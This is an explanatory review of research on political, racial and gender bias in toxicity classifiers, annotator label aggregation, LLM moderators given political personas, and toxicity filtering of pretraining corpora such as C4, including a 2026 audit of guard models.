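The hardest cases would be those the two groups of raters disagree on. Many conservatives would consider "Trans women are men" a civil statement of fact, while many liberals would consider it an insult. The researchers could report a separate error rate for each group's labels, but a single rate would require deciding whose judgement counts.

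## Whose judgement do the classifiers learn?

Most classifiers learn from annotators, who often disagree about what is offensive, partly along political lines. In one American study, conservatives rated racist posts as less offensive, and swearing as more offensive, than liberals did. But when researchers compared nine classifiers with annotators from each party, the classifiers' ratings were no closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans. In newer systems that follow a written policy, whoever drafts the policy makes many of the choices that annotators used to make.

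### From several labels to one

Developers usually have several people label each text and then combine the labels. Developers can take the majority's label, average the labels or ask an expert to settle disputes, as Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) explain in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*.

Suppose five annotators read the comment "Illegal aliens should all be sent home." Three are Democrats, who mark it as toxic, and two are Republicans, who don't. By majority vote the label is "toxic", and the classifier learns from it as if all five had agreed. If one of the Democrats had been a Republican, the label would have been "not toxic". Averaging the votes would give a label of 0.6 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, so the classifier could learn that the annotators disagreed, but not that they split by party.

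Majority voting can also exaggerate a lean among the annotators. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) recruited 117 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, for the pilot of *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*. Of these, 66% were Democrats and 23% Republicans. If a developer drew panels of five at random from a large pool like this, about 78% of panels would label a comment toxic if it offended every Democrat and nobody else. Only about 8% would do so if it offended every Republican and nobody else. Averaging the labels instead would give scores of 0.66 and 0.23, which reflect the lean without enlarging it. People rarely split so neatly by party, so the real effect would be smaller.

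Prabhakaran and colleagues looked for such a lean in a dataset whose 1,481 annotators had stated their politics. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Annotators' agreement with the majority label, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance), averaged 0.42 for moderates, 0.40 for conservatives and 0.38 for liberals. These differences were not statistically significant, but agreement was significantly higher among white annotators (0.42) than Black annotators (0.37). However, the annotators were judging whether texts were positive or negative, which probably divides liberals and conservatives less than judging what is offensive.

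The method of combining labels matters only when annotators disagree. For sexist posts, *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) found that majority labels captured opinion well in clear cases. But *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found frequent disagreement in HateXplain, a dataset in which three people labelled each post "hateful", "offensive" or "normal". They disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. A classifier trained on the majority labels reproduced them for 80% of the unanimous test posts but only 58% of the disputed ones. Training it on the share of votes for each label did not help.

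In 43% of the disputed HateXplain test posts, the annotators disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive, which wouldn't affect a classifier that counts both as toxic. The dataset doesn't record the annotators' politics, so we can't tell how many of the other disputes were political. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, cites a finding that changing who sat on the annotation panel changed 14% of toxicity decisions.

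### Attitudes to race and free speech

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked what annotators believed as well as how they rated posts. In the larger of two samples, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swear words that didn't refer to any group. The participants also answered questions about their politics and seven attitudes. This table shows how each correlated with ratings of the anti-Black posts:

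| Participants with more of this attitude | Rated the posts as offensive | Rated the posts as racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs (denying racial inequality or resenting minorities) | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that offensive speech should be free from censorship | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Belief that hate speech harms its targets | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | −0.24 |
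| Belief in a "correct" English | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |

Squaring the correlation shows that politics accounts for about 19% of the variation in how racist people found these posts. Much of the disagreement was probably about degree, since white participants, who made up 85% of the sample, rated the posts 3.59 out of 5 for offensiveness on average.

Part of the link with racist beliefs arises because the posts overlap with the scale that measures them. In one post, someone claims that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal", and the scale partly measures whether people deny racial inequality. Anyone who denies it is likely to agree with the post and so unlikely to call it racist. In another post, someone asks why there is no white history month. Whether an annotator finds such posts toxic depends partly on what they think of the opinion, so a classifier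 trained mostly on liberals' labels could learn to flag posts for the opinions they express.

Attitudes mattered much less for posts in African American English. People with racist beliefs were slightly more likely to rate these posts as racist (a correlation of 0.09). The correlation for conservatism was 0.08, just short of statistical significance. Each accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Conservatives also found the swearing more offensive (a correlation of 0.17).

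The second sample was closer to ordinary annotation. Its 173 participants rated 571 posts, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rating each post. People with racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, but this time Sap and colleagues report no significant link between conservatism and ratings of those posts. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as both more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

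A mostly liberal group of annotators would therefore be likely to flag more anti-Black posts but fewer posts for dialect or swearing, so their politics are a poor explanation for the over-flagging of African American English. Annotators' race didn't explain it here either, because Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect. Race seems to matter more in other datasets. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) linked polarised toxicity ratings to annotators' ethnicity in every dataset it tested except the one by Sap and colleagues.

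Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with Perspective's scores. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. The researchers suggest that Perspective underestimates the toxicity of anti-Black posts much as people with racist beliefs do. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference between the two correlations was not quite significant (p = 0.056) and a correlation shows only that two sets of scores rise and fall together, not that both are too low. The researchers call this part of their work a pilot study.

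### Are classifiers closer to Democrats or Republicans?

For their main study, Weerasooriya and colleagues recruited 267 Democrats, 266 Republicans and 220 Independents to judge 2,310 YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. About 20 people judged each comment, including at least six from each political group.

The researchers compared the majority view in each group with the majority verdict of nine classifiers. They had trained eight of these on public datasets of offensive language, and the ninth was Detoxify. The table gives the kappa for each pair:

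| Pair | General comments | Comments on abortion | Comments on guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers and Republicans | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Classifiers and Democrats | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Classifiers and Independents | 0.17 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Republicans and Democrats | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Democrats and Independents | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Independents and Republicans | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.03 |

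On general comments, the classifiers agreed about equally with all three groups on what was offensive, and slightly more with Republicans on what was not. This counts against the simple claim that classifiers have learned Democrats' idea of offence. They matched every group poorly, and Republicans and Democrats agreed with each other more than either did with the classifiers.

Swearing may partly explain why the classifiers weren't closer to Democrats. Classifiers react strongly to it, and Republicans marked 94% of the general comments containing "fuck" as offensive, compared with 88% for Democrats. But Democrats objected to some comments without swearing that Republicans accepted, such as one dismissing concern about COVID deaths as fear-mongering. Weerasooriya and colleagues suggest that these comments may have offended Democrats by conflicting with liberal views.

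Kappa can be close to zero even when two groups agree on most comments, if nearly all the comments get the same label, so the near-zero figures for abortion and guns don't necessarily show widespread disagreement. The study also doesn't rule out uneven flagging by viewpoint. A classifier could agree equally often with both parties and still make more of its mistakes on conservative comments, or on liberal ones, and the researchers didn't sort the comments by the position they took.

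The participants also predicted what the other groups would find offensive, which tests whether annotators could correct for their own politics by imagining how others would react. On general comments, Democrats and Independents agreed fairly well with each other about what would offend Republicans (0.49), but less well with what Republicans themselves said (0.37 and 0.35). On abortion, Republicans and Independents agreed more closely about what would offend Democrats (0.57), yet their predictions were no better than chance. Developers often treat high agreement among annotators as a sign of good labels, but it can simply reflect a shared misconception.

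People also often find a comment offensive without wanting it removed. Democrats and Republicans each thought that only 23% of the general comments they found offensive should be banned from social media. A site that removes everything a classifier labels offensive would therefore remove much more than either party's annotators wanted.

### Training on one party's labels

Showing that annotators' politics can carry over into a classifier requires training a separate model on each party's labels. Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hope vs. Hate*, using YouTube comments on news about LGBTQ+ people. They recruited 375 people and split 3,750 comments among them so that one Democrat, one Republican and one Independent labelled each comment as positive, negative or neutral towards LGBTQ+ people, or as irrelevant. The researchers then trained one copy of Llama 3 on each group's labels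 and ran all three on 150,000 new comments.

| Pair | Agreement between annotators (kappa) | Agreement between models (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Independents | 0.477 | 0.670 |
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.408 | 0.572 |
| Independents and Republicans | 0.396 | 0.573 |

The models agreed with one another more than the annotators did, presumably because training smooths out individual quirks and all three started from the same model. But the Republican model still differed from the other two. It gave a positive label to a comment defending transphobia and a negative label to one criticising the ban on transgender people in the military. The other two models gave each comment the opposite label.

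These models classified comments by their attitude to LGBTQ+ people, not by toxicity. But a developer who removed "negative" comments would remove different ones depending on whose labels the model was trained on. Pofcher and colleagues also trained a model on the majority label, so the Republican's answer had no effect whenever the Democrat and the Independent agreed.

### Language models as judges

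Developers increasingly use general-purpose language models as moderators. The persona experiment in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* started from 200,000 short descriptions of imaginary people. Each model answered a political questionnaire as each person, and the researchers selected the personas whose answers were the most extreme. The models then judged 688 Reddit posts, all hateful towards a political group.

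The odds of detection are the share of posts a model flags divided by the share it misses. In this table, an odds ratio above 1 means that left-wing personas had higher odds of detecting hate against the group, and a ratio below 1 means that right-wing personas did:

| Target of the hate | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 2.14 | 1.98 | 2.19 |
| Communists | 2.47 | 1.63 | 1.78 |
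| Democrats | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.93 |
| Left-wingers | 2.12 | 1.74 | 2.23 |
| Right-wingers | 1.76 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Republicans | 1.54 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Conservatives | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The larger models tended to detect more of the hate against their persona's own side, and this tendency was strongest in Llama-3.1-70B. Its left-wing personas detected 65% of the hate against Democrats, while its right-wing personas detected 49%. For hate against Republicans, the left-wing personas detected 56% and the right-wing personas 68%. The overall detection rates imply that most of the posts attacked the left, so the results for right-wing targets are based on fewer posts.

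Personas had much less effect on the detection of hate speech in general. On a broader dataset, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy was 78% with or without them, and the share of texts it flagged varied only from 32% to 37% across personas from the four corners of the political map.

The experiment shows that a model can apply a partisan standard when someone instructs it to. An operator could therefore introduce a slant on purpose, or by accident with a persona chosen for another reason. The experiment doesn't show that the model has such a slant by default. To find out, researchers would have to run the same posts without a persona and compare how often the model missed hate against each side. Because every post was hateful, the experiment also can't show whether a model with a persona would flag harmless political opinions.

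Pofcher and colleagues tested models without personas or extra training. GPT-4o mini matched 59.6% of the Democrats' labels, 58.6% of the Independents' and 55.2% of the Republicans'. Llama 3 and Mistral also matched the Republicans' labels least often, with rates about three to four percentage points lower than for the Democrats' labels. This is some evidence of a small default lean on this subject. The gap could also arise if the Republican annotators were less consistent with one another, because their labels would then be harder for any model to match.

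A model's political lean may not have much effect on how it judges other people's text. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three models with different leans to score the political values in chatbots' answers, and the models agreed closely (kappas of 0.84 to 0.91). But on average they placed a supposedly balanced answer slightly to the left. Scoring an answer's politics is also a different task from deciding whether to remove it.

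### When a written policy decides

Developers can reduce the influence of annotators' opinions by giving annotators a written definition of what to flag. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) argues that majority voting suits this approach, since annotators are supposed to apply a shared standard and frequent disagreement is a warning sign. If developers instead want a diverse group's own opinions, the majority should not override the minority.

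Giving annotators a written definition moves the political choice to whoever writes it. One policy might forbid "denying a person's gender identity", for example, and another "insulting people because of their gender identity". The sentence "Trans women are men" would break the first policy but arguably not the second. Democratic and Republican annotators could apply either policy identically, so comparing their labels would reveal no problem. Yet a classifier trained under the first policy would flag a view that many conservatives hold.

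A developer using a guard model that accepts custom policies can make this change without collecting new labels. Annotators still influence the result, because the model learned to interpret words like "insulting" from labelled examples. Sap and colleagues point out that some earlier datasets had detailed definitions and still produced classifiers that over-flagged African American English. They add that some dataset compilers deliberately chose annotators with liberal views.

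It isn't clear how much a policy's wording matters in practice. When Fasching and Lelkes reworded their request to rate hate speech, the models' answers hardly changed, but none of their prompts defined hate speech. A better test would give one guard model several policies, written by people from different parties, and have it classify the same matched political statements under each.

If a company publishes its policy, outsiders can read it and argue that it should be different. OpenAI's definition of hate, for example, covers religion but not politics. Annotators are harder to check because developers often don't ask about their politics. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of anti-immigrant comments on TikTok, used six annotators in Germany who were not selected by political orientation, and lists this as a limitation. To find a political slant in labels like these,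 someone would have to get people with known politics to label the same comments.

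## What does filtering training text with these classifiers remove?

Filters remove abuse and pornography, but they also remove a disproportionate share of text in minority dialects and text that mentions gay people or women. In experiments, models trained on filtered text became worse at predicting text by and about minorities. Researchers know much less about the political text that filters remove. A 2026 audit found that guard models flag some political opinions, but it didn't count how many came from each side.

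### From a web crawl to a training corpus

Much training text starts as a crawl, a mass download of web pages. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, publishes crawls that anyone can use. A developer then discards most of the pages in stages, usually starting with the checks that need the least computation.

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a pipeline that first filters pages by web address. It discards a page if its site is on a list of 4.6 million domains, or if words in the address add up to a high enough score. This removes any harmless page on a listed site without checking its text. The pipeline then extracts the text of the remaining pages and removes those that are not in English (about half), low-quality pages (24% of the rest) and duplicates.

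Developers may also filter the text itself for toxicity, with a blocklist or a classifier. This is less common than filtering for quality, which usually means keeping text that resembles a trusted source such as Wikipedia. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) lists 17 well-known language models. All had a quality filter, but only four had a toxicity filter, and only one of those, Google's LaMDA, filtered for toxicity with a classifier.

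Perspective's documentation suggests filtering thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose. The developer must also decide whether a flag removes one sentence or the whole document, which can matter more than the threshold. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences, and its mistakes are independent. If one flag removes the whole document, the developer loses about 5% of harmless documents with five sentences and about 39% of those with 50.

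Scoring the whole document at once avoids that problem but can miss text beyond the classifier's length limit. Hartmann and colleagues report a 501-character limit for Perspective, so it would have scored a long page only on its opening unless the developer split the page up.

### What the C4 blocklist removed

C4, short for Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web pages that Google researchers made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Google trained its T5 model on C4, and many other developers later used it too. The researchers deleted lines that did not end in punctuation and pages with fewer than five sentences. They also deleted every page that contained any word on a public list of "bad" words. The list was originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting those words, and it includes "sex" as well as slurs.

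Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 without its blocklist to see what the list had removed. The list had cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of under 8%, but it had removed 21% of the tokens (words and punctuation marks). The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, as one would expect if a single listed word can remove a page of any length.

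The researchers sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters of similar text. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics.

Mentions of sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than mentions of race or ethnicity. The researchers read a small sample of the removed pages and judged that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, so they were not what the list was meant to catch. Some of these pages were about same-sex relationships, including legislative debates about same-sex marriage.

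The filter presumably removed those debates because "same-sex" contains a word on the list. Supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage both use the term, so the loss need not favour either side. It could favour one side if that side more often wrote "marriage equality" or "traditional marriage" instead, but the researchers did not sort the removed pages by position.

They also estimated each page's dialect, using the model that Sap and colleagues applied to tweets. The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in what the model calls Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

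The 42% may partly reflect how the model identifies a dialect, which is from the words on a page. The blocklist contains a form of the n-word that is common in African American English tweets. That word makes the model more likely to assign a page to the dialect and also guarantees that the page is removed. Pages in the dialect without the word may be assigned to another category and so not be counted.

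The blocklist also explains only part of the scarcity of African American English in C4. The dialect makes up 0.07% of the finished corpus and, judging by the removal rates, would have made up only about 0.11% without the blocklist. Most of the scarcity comes from what people publish on web pages, what Common Crawl collects, the other filters, or the model's failure to recognise the dialect outside Twitter.

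### What happens to a model trained on filtered text

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models on C4 after removing documents above a certain Perspective score. Because the blocklist had already been applied to C4, only 0.6% of its documents scored 0.5 or more. The researchers therefore used much lower thresholds than moderators do, and most of the text they removed was unlikely to be toxic according to its Perspective score.

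They then had each model write 25 continuations of each opening in RealToxicityPrompts. The last two columns of this table show how often at least one continuation scored above 0.5 on Perspective:

| Highest score allowed in training text | Share of C4 kept | After a toxic opening | After a harmless opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
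| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |

Filtering the training text made the models less toxic, but the researchers got better results by screening the output of a model trained on unfiltered text. When they had that model write up to four versions and used a separate classifier to choose one, the rates fell to 31% and 5%.

Welbl and colleagues measured how filtering changed the models' loss, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting the next token of a text. With the strictest filter, loss rose by 0.17 on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 0.9 on those most likely to be. Loss is a logarithm, so the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token fell by about 16% and 59%, respectively. Overall, the model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size.

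Filtering also raised the loss unevenly on harmless text, which may concern even a developer who doesn't mind a less toxic model being bad at predicting abuse. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised the loss more for the actresses. Among the ethnic groups tested, the unfiltered model was best at predicting sentences about Hispanic Americans, and filtering harmed predictions most for that group. Filtering can't simply have amplified these gaps from the original model, because they either didn't exist there or went in the opposite direction.

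Filtering also raised the loss more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White-aligned English, which had a lower loss to begin with (4.77 compared with 5.53). Some of the general rise may come from training on less text, since the strictest filter discarded more than three-quarters of C4. Training a model on a random 22% of the corpus would be a way to measure this effect. But there is no obvious reason why training on less text would harm predictions about actresses more than predictions about male actors.

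People who read the filtered models' writing noticed little of this. They found it almost as grammatical and comprehensible as the original model's. But an average over all topics could hide a problem with particular groups.

In the experiment, Perspective's over-flagging of identity terms made the most strictly filtered model look more toxic than it was. Human raters usually disagreed when Perspective gave a heavily filtered model's output a high score, and 30.2% of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". This is the opposite of the worry about using one classifier both to filter training text and to grade the finished model, which is that the filtered model will look less toxic than it is.

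### The same problem after pretraining

Filtering a smaller set of examples later in training has similar effects. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways to make GPT-2 less toxic. GPT-2 is an OpenAI model trained on lightly filtered web text. One way was to train the model further on comments that annotators had labelled harmless. The other three used a classifier or a second model to influence or select what GPT-2 wrote.

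"Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices" compared harmless tweets in African American English with versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English, so differences in topic can't explain the results. It measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Each method that changed the model's predictions raised perplexity more for African American English than for White-aligned English. One of them, PPLM, raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 for harmless White-aligned tweets and 4.3 for harmless tweets that mentioned minorities.

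The most extreme result comes from a method called GeDi. GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times higher for African American English, and at high strength GeDi made it almost 400 times higher. At that strength the model is of little use for any text, so the figure is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of what a user would experience.

Crowd workers also compared the models' continuations with GPT-2's. After openings in African American English, the modified models were more likely to change the subject. Crowd workers rated the continuations as less fluent than GPT-2's for three of the four methods. The exception was further training on harmless comments, the method closest to data filtering.

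### Less toxic models that are worse at recognising toxicity

A model trained on little abusive text may also be worse at detecting abuse. Welbl and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on each model's internal representations, the numbers it uses to encode a text. The classifier's F1 score was 0.78 with the unfiltered model and 0.73 with the most heavily filtered one, which they call a modest drop.

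Longpre and colleagues tested the trade-off more broadly by training 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered text. Models trained without text that had high Perspective scores wrote less toxic text but did worse on standard benchmarks. Removing the least toxic text instead improved performance on some tasks. Quality filters improved performance on most tasks, even though they left less text to train on, but they made the models more toxic.

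This is less surprising given that documents with high toxicity scores were, on average, of higher quality than those with low scores. Books had the highest toxicity scores of any source and were also among the best-written. A novel with a violent scene can score highly for both toxicity and quality, so a toxicity filter can remove some of the best text in a corpus.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) goes further and argues for adding toxic text. A model whose training text was 10% toxic was easier to make less toxic afterwards, through instructions or by adjusting its internal state, than one trained only on clean text. If that holds for larger models, developers could keep the text that filters wrongly remove and control toxicity later. However, Xu and colleagues found that methods for reducing toxicity after training can have the same biases as the filters.

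### Which people do filters remove?

Developers now use many kinds of filter and often don't describe them. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and training datasets and identified eight approaches, ranging from lists of banned sites to classifiers and unpublished company policies. Gemini's developers, for example, say only that they filter harmful content according to their policies. The reports for ten of the models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mention no such filtering, though the developers may still have done some.

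Stranisci and Hardmeier then ran seven filters on sentences from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. They looked for named people and used Wikidata, a public database, to find each person's gender and origin. "Post-colonial" here means people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions in each group that each filter removed:

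| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase slur list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (threshold 0.8) | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality: similar to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
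| Quality: similar to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The blocklist and two of the classifiers removed sentences mentioning women much more often than sentences mentioning men, while Perspective removed both at almost equal rates. Pornography explains part of the difference. The most common occupation among the Western women in removed sentences was pornographic actor, which was not among the top five occupations before filtering.

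Some removals look like mistakes. The blocklist's most frequent matches included "dick", which in sentences about named people must often have been a first name. The Hatebase list's most frequent matches included "married to".

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering increases the underrepresentation of women. But the toxicity filters would lower women's share of the mentions only very slightly. C4's blocklist would reduce it from 21.5% to about 21.2%. The quality filters would raise it by much more, and the one based on pages shared on Reddit would bring it to about 25%.

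The two classifiers that removed more mentions of women often flagged different text: profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. Two developers who both say they removed toxic text may therefore have removed largely different sentences. These results all come from filtering individual sentences, and a developer who discarded whole documents would lose more text.

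### Transgender people and women in a 2026 audit

In June 2026, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, published a larger audit that covers guard models as well as filters. It also counts mentions of groups, such as "transgender", instead of only named people. The table shows the share of sentences mentioning each group that each system flagged:

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
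|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase slur list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

These rates are so high because the researchers calculated them only from the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. The guard models rated only 1.5% to 4.2% as unsafe among 257,210 sentences from the same documents that no filter had flagged. Llama Guard's 38.1% rate for sentences about transgender people therefore applies only to sentences a filter had already flagged, and the audit doesn't report how often Llama Guard flags such sentences in ordinary text.

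The audit's conclusion that all the systems over-flag marginalised groups is also too broad. C4's blocklist and the three guard models flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones. The slur list and the FastText classifier flagged transgender mentions slightly less often, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing.

The four systems that did show the gap all flag sexual content. C4's blocklist consists largely of sexual words, and the guard models treat sexual content as a hazard. If more of the sentences about transgender people came from pornographic sites, all four would flag them more often even if the word "transgender" itself had no effect. Replacing "transgender" with "cisgender" in the same sentences, as in a template test, would show whether the word itself affects what the guard models flag.

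Sexual content probably also explains the audit's strangest result, the flagging rates for sentences that mentioned Central Americans. C4's blocklist flagged 99.3% of them, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%, but the FastText classifier flagged only 8.1%. The researchers treat this as the erasure of a marginalised group and offer no cause. But a blocklist only matches words and can't learn a prejudice, so nearly all of these sentences must have contained a word on the list.

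Many may have come from a few pornographic or escort sites that sort their pages by nationality. The United Nations region used in the audit includes Mexico, and "Mexican" is a plausible label on such sites. Repeated text from one site would also make the result look more certain than it is, because the statistical test for these rates treats each sentence as independent.

The figures for other regions fit this explanation. Across the ten regions in the audit, the share of sentences flagged by C4's blocklist correlates with the share flagged by Qwen3Guard at 0.93, or 0.88 without Central America. Counting the websites that the Central American sentences came from would be a simple way to test the explanation.

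### Would people have kept the flagged text?

For the same audit, two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those a guard model had flagged.

Nine out of ten flags may not be wrong in general, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, where at least one system has to be wrong. They also asked the students to weigh the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, so a student could consider a sentence offensive and still keep it. The two students agreed on 85% of their decisions, but their kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.46 because both kept most sentences. Other readers might have removed many more sentences.

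The students could also explain their decisions, and the researchers grouped the explanations. Among the sentences the students wanted to keep, the largest group (76) contained practical information, such as how doctors examine warts, and the second largest (54) expressed political viewpoints. But the students also marked 17 sentences for removal because of politically slanted framing.

In one of the 54 sentences, the writer claims that the Democratic Party is using asylum as a pretext to bring in large numbers of foreigners as voters. None of the four filters flagged it, so a developer using any of them would have kept it in the training text. All three guard models did flag it, and a developer who used one to screen conversations might have blocked it.

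The sentence is more hostile than "The country should admit fewer immigrants", and it accuses a party of bad faith. The guard models may have reacted to the accusation, the description of foreigners, or the position on immigration. A matched accusation against Republicans would help to separate these explanations, but the audit doesn't include one. It also doesn't report how many of the 54 sentences leaned left or right, or how many of them each system flagged.

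Qwen3Guard's policy has a category for politically sensitive topics, so it flags some political text by design. That category accounted for 22.8% of its unsafe verdicts on the sentences that every filter had passed. If a developer used Qwen3Guard to clean a training corpus, it would probably remove more political text than a toxicity classifier would. Any political slant in the removed text would depend on what Alibaba counts as sensitive, and the audit doesn't break the category down by topic or political side.

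## Does filtering training text shift a model's politics?

Nobody has shown that filtering training text shifts a model's politics. Training a model on partisan text can change its political answers, and left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in the corpora researchers have examined. But no one seems to have trained models on the same corpus with and without the text a toxicity filter flags, then compared their politics.

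A filter can give a model a political slant only if all of the following are true:

1. The filter removes a larger share of one side's text than of the other's. Some classifiers flag one side's social media posts slightly more often, but nobody has counted what a training filter removes from each side.
2. The removals noticeably change the balance of the corpus. Simple arithmetic suggests that they usually don't, although the balance on a single issue could change more.
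3. The model's answers follow the balance of its training text. Experiments support this for very large changes in the text, but not for changes as small as a filter would probably make.
4. Later training does not undo the shift. The evidence on this is mixed.

### The political balance of real corpora

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training text of three open models: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Two language models labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, a category that covers both balanced and non-political text. These results come from the paper's 2026 revision:

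| Training text | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of pretraining OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Post-training OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | Post-training OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

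Post-training is the fine-tuning and other work that makes a pretrained model respond as an assistant.

On a test set of news articles, the two models correctly labelled 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true left-to-right ratios may be higher. They also labelled 14% of the neutral articles as partisan. That rate should be far lower for recipes and computer manuals, but even a 1% error rate would account for about 4,500 of the 28,456 documents they labelled left or right in Dolma 3.

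As a check, Ceron and colleagues matched documents to a list of American news outlets, and 80% to 86% of the matched documents came from left-leaning ones. But 74 of the 94 outlets on the list, or 79%, were left-leaning, so the makeup of the list could explain much of this result.

*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) found a similar lean in C4, the corpus that Google filtered with a blocklist. Language models labelled text on 15 political topics while adopting several personas. C4 leaned clearly left on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion rights but was roughly balanced on economic topics.

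All these figures describe finished corpora, so they can't show whether a toxicity filter created the lean, reduced it or left it unchanged. Researchers could measure how C4's blocklist affected its political balance by labelling the corpus with and without the blocklist, using the same method for both. Dodge and colleagues have already rebuilt the version without it.

### How much would a filter have to remove?

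Without such a comparison, we can at least calculate how lopsided a filter's removals would have to be. The sample from Dolma 3 contained 18,196 left-leaning and 10,260 right-leaning documents. After filtering:

New ratio = old ratio × (1 − share of left-leaning text removed) / (1 − share of right-leaning text removed)

As a hypothetical example, if a filter removed 3% of the left-leaning documents and 5% of the right-leaning ones, about 17,650 and 9,747 would remain. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents would rise from 1.77 to 1.81, and the left-leaning share of the partisan total would rise from 63.9% to 64.4%, even though the filter removed right-leaning text at about 1.7 times the rate.

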